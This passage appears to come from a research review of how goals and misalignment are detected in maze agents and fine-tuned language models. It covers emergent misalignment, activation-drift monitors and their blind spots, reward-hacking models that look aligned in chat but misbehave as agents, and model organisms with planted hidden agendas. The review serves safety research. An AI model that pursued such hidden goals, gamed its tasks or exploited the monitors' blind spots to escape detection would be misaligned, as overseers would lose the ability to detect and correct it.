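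### The cheese-tracking channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on the cheese maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The researchers studied a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze.

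They looked at these maps for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with positive activations near the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations in each of 200 mazes with activations from another maze, and checked whether the agent's most probable action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

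Changing one activation out of 32,768 could redirect the agent. Setting a point in channel 55 to a large positive value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Success was measured by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target. Across all targets in 13 by 13 mazes, this figure was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

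They also built a vector for each of the two apparent goals. The cheese vector was the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze. For the corner vector, they compared a maze with a version in which the highest reachable point on the right was further up.

| Change to the activations | Effect at the dividing square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The agent was much less likely to head for the cheese |
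| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | The agent was more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | The agent was no less likely to head for the corner |
| Add the corner vector and subtract the cheese vector | Both of the successful effects occurred together |

These vectors are evidence that the network uses information about the cheese and the corner, but they cannot be used to strengthen or weaken a goal at will. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may have kept the agent from detecting the cheese without changing how it would respond to cheese it did detect.

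This agent represents the cheese's position even though it sometimes goes to the corner, so a probe for that position would not distinguish it from an agent that always seeks cheese.

### Several goals or one trade-off

Mini and colleagues argue that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A model using three distances correctly predicted 82.4% of its choices. One was the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the other two were the straight-line and path distances to the cheese from the square where the two routes split. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for path length, so visually close cheese seems to have attracted the agent even when the path was long.

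*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, reaches a similar conclusion. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. Subtle features of the environment seemed to determine which goal they pursued, though the choice often couldn't be explained.

However, an agent with a single objective that weighed the closeness of the cheese against the attraction of the corner would also choose the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Mini and colleagues' statistics do not distinguish such an agent from one that switches between two goals, though the distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour.

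Agents' objectives may differ in degree, which matters when comparing them. Two agents could both have channels that track the cheese and both be drawn to the corner, but differ in how close the cheese must be before they go for it. If the cheese was always near the corner in training, that threshold would rarely affect their actions there. To tell the agents apart, a similarity score would have to detect a small difference in how later layers combine the same information about the cheese and the corner.

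### Looking for goals in other small agents

Researchers have also searched for goals in agents that were not chosen for having learned a proxy. One informal study used a Transformer agent with about 5 million parameters that had learned to play Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's likely current goals from its activations. But probes given only the agent's raw observations were equally accurate, since the surroundings and the inventory often make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

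This failure shows why a probe needs a control. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, gives another example. Suppose a probe is meant to find the height of whichever object the instruction names. If a red mug was the only target in the probe's training data, the probe could succeed by always reporting the mug's height. It would pass a test on similar data without having found a representation of the target as such.

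The Craftax researchers had more success with weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned agent on the new task. The researchers thought that these weights strengthened existing reflexes tied to particular goals. They found no general planning mechanism that they could direct toward an arbitrary goal, and their method works only for goals that a copy has already been fine-tuned on.

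In another informal project, a researcher trained a small agent on a 4 by 4 grid containing keys of different colours. The reward alternated between favouring the purple key and the blue one. With all ten random seeds, the agent learned to collect the right key in each phase, and it eventually adapted to each switch far faster than it had first learned the task. The researcher inferred that the network might have a separable component for the goal. That component has not been located, so the fast relearning is the only evidence for it. Weights about equally suited to both tasks could also explain the fast relearning.

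The saved versions of this agent would still be useful for studying fine-tuning drift. A researcher could compare a version that seeks the blue key with the purple-seeking version that follows it and the blue-seeking version after that. If the two blue-seeking versions resembled each other more than either resembled the purple-seeking one, additional training alone would not easily explain the difference. However, every level contains both keys, so the versions behave differently on ordinary inputs. Comparing them would therefore not test whether activations reveal a difference that ordinary behavior doesn't show.

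### CKA and action choices in MiniGrid

The most direct evidence on similarity scores in reinforcement learning comes from a master's thesis, *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?* (Yellapragada, 2020). Yellapragada trained PPO agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, to get from the top left corner of an empty room to the bottom right. For each pair of agents, Yellapragada computed two scores on states from both agents' episodes. One was linear CKA between the agents' features after the convolutional layers. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

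If similar representations go with similar actions, the correlation between the two scores should be strongly negative. The table shows this correlation for each combination of room sizes.

| Room used for testing | Trained on 5×5 | Trained on 6×6 | Trained on 8×8 | Trained on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | −0.46 | −0.68 | −0.78 | −0.89 |
| 6×6 | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.70 | −0.92 |
| 8×8 | −0.57 | −0.85 | −0.63 | −0.84 |

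The average correlation was −0.72, close to the −0.75 that Yellapragada found for image classifiers. But there were many exceptions, including pairs with the same CKA and quite different actions. The slope also varied between room sizes, so the same CKA score corresponded to different degrees of disagreement. Some of the strongest correlations came from agents trained in the largest room, which had fewer pairs.

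Yellapragada wondered whether the layers after the measured features were powerful enough to obscure the relationship. Narrowing the next layer from 64 units to 8 and measuring CKA there strengthened the average correlation only slightly, to −0.78, and many exceptions remained.

These correlations may reflect differences in competence more than differences in objectives. All the agents were trained for the same goal, and the comparisons included mediocre and poor agents as well as ones that solved the task. A good agent and a poor agent probably differ in both features and actions, which would produce a negative correlation even if CKA could not distinguish two good agents. Good agents with the same goal can also take different actions. One might walk along the top wall first and another down the left wall, with both taking about equally short routes to the corner.

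Yellapragada also built two image classifiers to show that a high CKA does not guarantee similar outputs. Both used the same frozen network to extract 512 features from pictures of cats and dogs, but each masked a different set of them. One was trained on the correct labels and the other on reversed labels. CKA between their features was 0.99, while the rank correlation between their outputs was as low as −0.95. CKA was high because Yellapragada measured it before the masks, and the networks diverged only after that point. The pair is therefore a practical example of networks with the same hidden layer and different readouts.

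### Predicting goals from training-like states

No study published by November 2026 appears to have used similarity scores on states like those in training to predict which goal a reinforcement-learning agent would pursue in other states. Several closely related studies use other evidence or predict something else.

The closest successful result comes from Transformers trained on simple artificial tasks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models that had perfect accuracy on familiar data but could follow different rules on unfamiliar data. They could predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on familiar data alone. These patterns show how strongly a Transformer uses each part of its input when it processes another. The result is good evidence that internal activity can reveal a difference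 that doesn't show in a model's outputs on familiar data. However, when the researchers disabled parts of the models, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so it was a useful sign of the rule but not its cause.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) measured the geometry of each class's activations in image classifiers shown familiar images. Two of the measures, including an estimate of how many dimensions matter for separating the classes, predicted how well a network's features would work for new classes, even among networks with nearly identical accuracy on the old ones. Because the paper tested how useful the features were, its method could predict that a model will perform badly but not what it will do instead.

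Researchers can sometimes read a policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent trained in a room where the goal and some lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed that it had not learned to seek the goal. This approach required no comparison with another agent, but it works only when the policy is small enough for a person to read.

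An agent's training history can also predict its preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, either in one stage or in two stages with different goals. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. When each object was assigned a score, the scores predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

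In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on an object raises both until they add up to T. Suppose all features start at zero and the agent learns them equally fast. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" are each worth T/2. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already gives it a value of T/2, so training adds only T/4 to "red" and T/4 to "ring". The red ring is then worth T and the red cross 5T/4, so the agent should prefer the red cross even though it was most recently trained on the red ring.

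The full model also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how training on one feature affects others. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. But the study used only one seed per training history, and the model gives the same prediction for every seed, so it could not have predicted which of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents would prefer the green line. A comparison of activations would be most useful if it could explain such differences between seeds.

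### What a direct test would need

A researcher could run the missing test on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents by giving every agent the same set of levels containing a yellow line and recording its activations at several layers. Using each agent's own episodes would not work for CKA, because matching rows in two agents' activation matrices could then describe unrelated mazes.

With 100 agents, the researcher would test across 4,950 pairs whether agents with more similar activations also have more similar preferences between the green line and the gem. Each agent appears in 99 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researcher could therefore shuffle the preferences among the agents and repeat the calculation many times to see how large a correlation could arise by chance. A stricter test would be to predict the preferences of agents that were not used to choose the layer or the measure.

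Researchers would need to check competence separately, since weak agents could distort the result, as they may have done in MiniGrid. The outcome of this check depends on how agents choose actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested agents in the Procgen game Miner both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The same agents averaged 5.93 points on new levels when sampling and 0.60 when taking the most probable action, while purely random play earned 1.17. A researcher using only the most probable action could have concluded that competent agents had no goal.

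The test should also include the agents' action probabilities on the yellow-line levels as a rival predictor. Small differences in these probabilities might reveal the preference just as well, which would make it unnecessary to examine the agents' internal representations. Raw probabilities can mislead too, because many Procgen actions have identical effects. Keshari found that between 32% and 66% of the entropy (randomness) in agents' policies was spread over such equivalent actions. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions first would prevent two agents from looking different only because they use different actions to make the same move.

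## Language models that become misaligned during fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a language model can compare the result with the original model. The fine-tuned model starts with the original's neurons, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningful, unlike for two maze agents with different random starting weights. But fine-tuning on any data changes activations, so the difficulty is telling harmful changes from ordinary ones.

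### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and stories that endorse reckless sports. Researchers measure it by asking a model open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score below 30.

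Different harmful datasets seem to change a model in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) most involved in the misalignment. Three of the top five were in the same place in every fine-tuned model, and their activations in one model could partly replace those in another. A detector fitted to some harmful datasets may therefore work on others. However, the effect of fine-tuning also depends on the original model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

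### From trait directions to an alarm

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks a model every ten training steps. It uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

The first step is to find a direction for each trait in the original model's activations. The researchers wrote five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, and paired each with the same 30 questions. They then recorded one layer's activations at the end of each input, before the model answered. If h̄⁺ is the average over the 150 encouraging inputs and h̄⁻ the average over the 150 discouraging ones, the trait's direction is

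d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

They chose the layer by adding the directions to the activations and measuring how strongly the model's answers changed. This gives some evidence that the directions influence behaviour.

At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts, such as a request for help with loneliness, and average the activations. Let h̄₀ be this average before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k. The drift along a trait is then

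(h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d / ‖h̄₀‖,

and the seven values together form the drift vector. CKA on the same prompts would not register this average shift at all, because it first subtracts each network's mean activations.

Finally, a regression model predicts the misalignment rate from the drift vector, and the detector raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. The main version uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers fitted one for each language model, using checkpoints with measured misalignment rates from fine-tuning on four calibration datasets. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some answers to harmful requests, and harmless mathematics problems.

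### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned each on three new datasets with three random seeds, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to 72 questions were misaligned. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The detector missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the other 251.

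| Information given to the regression model | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along its seven main directions of variation | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the drift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

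The detector missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions and 36.9% when it used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, so the choice of traits matters. But the traits' names do not reliably describe what changed in the model, since the detector made the same decisions with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility as with its full set of seven, and it missed only 2.8% with honesty alone.

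The size of the drift is a poor guide to misalignment, partly because harmless training also causes drift. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but their profiles across the seven traits differed, and one had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the other 29.2%.

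The low error rates depend on how closely the test resembled the calibration data. All the dangerous checkpoints in the test came from two datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of subtle misinformation, which included medical advice. The third dataset, number sequences with sinister associations, did not make these models misaligned. When the researchers left out each calibration dataset in turn and tested on it, the detector's accuracies on dangerous and safe checkpoints averaged only about 72%. With the bad medical advice left out of calibration, the Qwen and Gemma detectors missed every dangerous checkpoint from that dataset, and Llama's missed 85%.

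This may be partly because a random forest cannot predict a rate higher than the highest in its calibration data. In a later test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from an enlarged calibration set, and the detector missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed stories about reckless sports, it missed 68.0%. The calibration data for Qwen and Gemma then contained no dangerous checkpoints. A detector thus seems to need examples of the model in a misaligned state, though these can concern a different subject.

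The choice of regression model also affects the false alarm rate. Gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, performed about as well as the random forest on the calibration data, but it falsely flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints in the main test.

The behavioural labels are also imprecise. With 72 scored answers, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers counts as safe and one with five as dangerous. If the true rate is 6%, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so labels near the threshold depend partly on chance. The labels do not seem to depend much on the judge, though, since a second judging model gave the same label to the final checkpoint of all 36 runs.

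### A matched harmless fine-tune

To test whether the detector responds to harmful content or just to fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt in the dataset of stories that endorse reckless sports. They then fine-tuned each model once on the reckless stories and once on the safe ones, with the same settings.

| Model | Drift from safe stories, relative to reckless ones | Actual misalignment rate (reckless; safe) | Predicted rate (reckless; safe) |
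|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 22.2%; 0% | 16.3%; 3.4% |
| Qwen | 65% | 7.4%; 0.5% | 6.4%; 2.5% |
| Mistral | about 36% | 26.4%; 0% | 14.7%; 4.3% |
| Gemma | about 31% | 21.7%; 0% | 16.3%; 0.6% |

Llama drifted almost three quarters as far after the safe stories as after the reckless ones, but its predicted misalignment rate was only about a fifth as high. Across all checkpoints, the detector missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates of 6% to 8.3%, where the labels are least certain.

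This is good evidence that the detector responds to more than the size of the drift. Still, the reckless stories caused more drift than the safe ones in every model, so a size threshold chosen for each model would also have separated the final checkpoints. The advantage of the trait profile is that a threshold calibrated on other datasets was roughly right.

Answers in matched datasets also need to be similar in length and style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and sound financial advice. Just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

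Rao and colleagues also tracked how the direction of change in the LoRA weights varied during training. Earlier work had linked a sharp turn in this direction to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found turns that did not coincide with it, and similar fluctuations whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. These findings and the poor result for the size of the weight change suggest that simple summaries of the weights are not enough, although the study covered only one model. For the 100 BERT models, however, distances between their weights did help to predict which shortcut they used.

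### Timing and transfer

The detector gives little advance warning. In the 24 runs of the main test that became dangerous, the first alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour 16 times, earlier four times and later four times. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources, because the 115 prompts require no written answers and no judge. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using the detector to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

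Its accuracy also depends on conditions remaining close to those of the calibration. The table shows results for the random forest.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded instructions for finding the trait directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| All weights trained, instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
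| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on its own data | 16.4% | 0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

The detector failed on Qwen 14B partly because of its threshold. A randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint still had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a safe one, and a linear regression model missed only 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints. But a developer could not tell whether a new model would behave like Phi-4 or like Qwen without measuring its misalignment rates, which the detector is supposed to make unnecessary.

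The failure on models that start out misaligned is more fundamental. The detector measures drift from the starting point, so these models have zero drift. Recalibration did not solve the problem, because the detector then flagged every checkpoint at thresholds from 5% to 15%.

Representations can also drift without harm, as they did in the mice that kept responding to an odour after its neural representation had changed. During a longer fine-tune on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. An alarm that also accounted for the number of training steps flagged none for three of the models and 2.8% for Gemma. It still detected every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice.

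### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Another way to separate harmful change from general drift is to compare two sets of prompts. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a distance based on linear CKA to measure how much fine-tuning changed each layer's representations of harmful and harmless requests. They then divided the distance for harmful requests by the distance for harmless ones, so a ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful requests.

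Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples can make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model. In the larger model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and below 1 in later layers.

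Zhu and colleagues used the ratio to decide which layers to protect during training, and did not test whether it could detect a loss of safety. To use it that way, researchers would need to know how much it varies across fine-tuning runs that leave safety intact. They would also need equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, because CKA scores are inflated when there are few inputs. In the first layers, both distances were close to zero, so their ratio means little there.

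After fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models therefore seemed to still represent whether a request was harmful but to use that information differently. A detector that checked only for this information would have missed the change, as with the two models that Shah and colleagues imagine.

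### Drift across fifteen dimensions of alignment

A single misalignment rate can also hide changes that cancel out. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, bias and power-seeking. It compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions.

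Supervised fine-tuning changed scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour improved and 30 got worse, so an overall average would have hidden most of the changes. Penalising the model for departing from its original output probabilities reduced the changes, including the improvements.

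For seven of the concepts, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's average activations for opposite examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. They divided this distance by the same distance in the original model. Across checkpoints and models, changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

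These correlations are encouraging because none of the training data was meant to cause misalignment. However, checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. The direction of the relationship also varied between concepts, so a developer would have to measure behaviour first to know whether a rising ratio was good or bad. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model, so a detector based on total drift would have missed the recovery.

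As with the DQN and PPO agents, a baseline has to come from the same training method as the model being tested. An amount of drift that is normal for supervised fine-tuning may be unusually large for reinforcement learning.

### Predicting a harmful action in advance

A more ambitious use of activations would be to stop a harmful action before the model takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three failed attempts to do this.

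The first monitor used a direction that perfectly distinguished a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model from its original. Its score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn to respond, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had begun for it.

In the second attempt, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly. But the best probe for the model's future behaviour was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six cases, probes trained on one subject gave no benefit on another.

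The third used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Adding these directions to the activations affected the model's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific when the researchers compared it with the effects of unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather.

These failures do not contradict the results of Nghiem and colleagues, who averaged over 115 prompts to judge a checkpoint and did not try to predict individual actions. But the result for Qwen shows that fine-tuning may leave a trace that easily distinguishes a model from its original but does not help predict what the model is about to do. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* takes a more optimistic approach, using linear probes for 18 "misalignment indicators". To be useful as advance warnings, these probes would have to pass the checks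 that Fomin and colleagues used, by working in new situations and responding specifically to the concept in question.

### A behavioural test with known precision

Internal monitoring is useful only if it reveals something that questioning the model does not, or reveals it with less effort. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed a behavioural test and reported how small a change it can detect. The test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, which check whether a model declines resources or powers that its task does not require. Another 30 questions concern human oversight, and 35 items are harmful requests.

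Each model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so the measured difference shows how much the results vary by chance. On the self-interest questions, the test could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, and in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Kaplan points out many published studies are much less precise than they seem. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

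Kaplan then fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and compared each fine-tuned model with a copy trained only on correct answers. Kaplan measured the internal traits with Nghiem and colleagues' code. The table gives the results for Qwen, with the internal measure as a percentage of its shift when all answers were harmful.

| Harmful share of answers | Self-interest drift with reasoning (points) | Self-interest drift without reasoning (points) | Shift along the power-seeking direction |
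|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers is the closest example here of a difference that doesn't show in ordinary behaviour. With reasoning on, it gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions about as often as the copy trained on correct advice. But its activations differed by far more than the 16% gap between two models trained with different seeds, and with reasoning off, its behaviour was very different too. In the model trained on 25% harmful answers, the internal shift was barely larger than the gap between seeds.

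The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Only 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the drift in the model trained on 75% harmful answers, and meaningless filler text may have removed some of it too. Reasoning may reduce the drift because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

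The internal measure also produced a false alarm. Training Qwen on correct advice moved it along the power-seeking direction without making its answers more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift caused by harmful content. A developer who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original could have wrongly concluded that it had become more power-seeking, so the comparison also needs a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data. The result does not refute the detector of Nghiem and colleagues, because Kaplan examined the traits separately rather than in the calibrated combination.

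In this experiment, a developer could have found the hidden drift by repeating the behavioural test without reasoning, and would not have needed to look at activations. Internal monitoring would have a greater advantage if nobody knew which condition would reveal the difference, or if a model deliberately behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested a model that hides its drift on purpose.

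People may not act on evidence of misalignment from inside a model, even if it is correct. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to be convincing unless it rests at least partly on behaviour. This favours using activations to decide where to look for problems, then confirming them with behavioural tests.

### Dispositions and objectives

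These studies measure tendencies to behave in certain ways, and probably none of them measures a learned objective. The standard misalignment rate is the share of bad answers to questions unrelated to the training data. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on harmful advice, the final rate was between 17% and 37%, so most of the scored answers were not misaligned. A model pursuing a harmful goal could answer this way, but so could one that sometimes imitates a bad adviser. Kaplan regards emergent misalignment as the erosion of existing alignment, which need not give a model a new goal.

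Kaplan's self-interest questions come closer to being separating inputs, because a model trying to gain more power would answer them differently from one trying only to complete its task. But they test only what a model says it would do. After training on entirely harmful advice, the same Qwen model gave aligned answers 84.5% of the time with reasoning and 44.8% without it. It is hard to attribute a single objective to such a model, as it was with the mouse that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

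Chat answers may also be a poor guide to what a model pursues when it acts. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat in coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

A better test would give fine-tuned models multi-step tasks in which gaining resources or avoiding correction conflicts with the assigned work. If a model competently pursued resources across such tasks, that would be evidence of a learned objective. Researchers could then check whether the model's activations on ordinary prompts had predicted this behaviour better than its answers to those prompts did.

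## Language models trained to have hidden preferences or objectives

Nghiem and colleagues' detector checks a fine-tuned model for drift along traits they chose in advance. An auditor who doesn't know which traits matter has to find and describe the differences between two models. Researchers call this model diffing. They usually compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, and they test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted or odd trait.

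### Facts, preferences and objectives

The planted traits vary a lot, although papers often describe them all as objectives.

| Kind of trait | Example |
|---|---|
| False fact | Cakes should bake at 450 °F |
| Preference | The model favours Italian dishes, or likes cats |
| Habit | The model mentions submarines whenever the subject is military |
| Game | The model gives hints about a secret word but never says it |
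| Agenda | The model promotes an invented dessert brand, or has a secret geopolitical loyalty |

Few of these traits clearly count as learned objectives. Training a model on a false fact about ovens changes what it says but can leave its goals the same. A preference for Italian food affects a model's recommendations, but the studies below did not test whether the models would take extra steps to get people to eat it. The secret-word game, Taboo, comes closer, because the model has to choose hints that lead the user to the word without saying it. A model that promotes a dessert brand might be pursuing sales, or it might only have learned to mention the brand when someone asks about dessert. If a method finds these traits, that is good evidence that it can detect what fine-tuning changed, but weaker evidence that it can detect objectives.

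### Average activation differences

The simplest method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the original and the fine-tuned model. They recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the difference over all samples. For position j this gives one vector,

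δⱼ = average of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ),

where h_ft,ⱼ and h_base,ⱼ are the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model.

They interpret this vector using Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 unrelated chat prompts, using the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. One of their models had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its difference vector produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into one about cat coffee.

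To measure how informative these results are, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained on. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject. Some agents could also send prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents could chat with the models but did not get the results.

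| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents with activation differences did far better, but mostly at identifying the subject of the training data. An auditor who knows only that a model was trained on medical text cannot tell whether its advice is now good or bad. The agent without any prompts reliably noticed the misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

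Minder and colleagues think that the vector is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's, leaving all other directions alone:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

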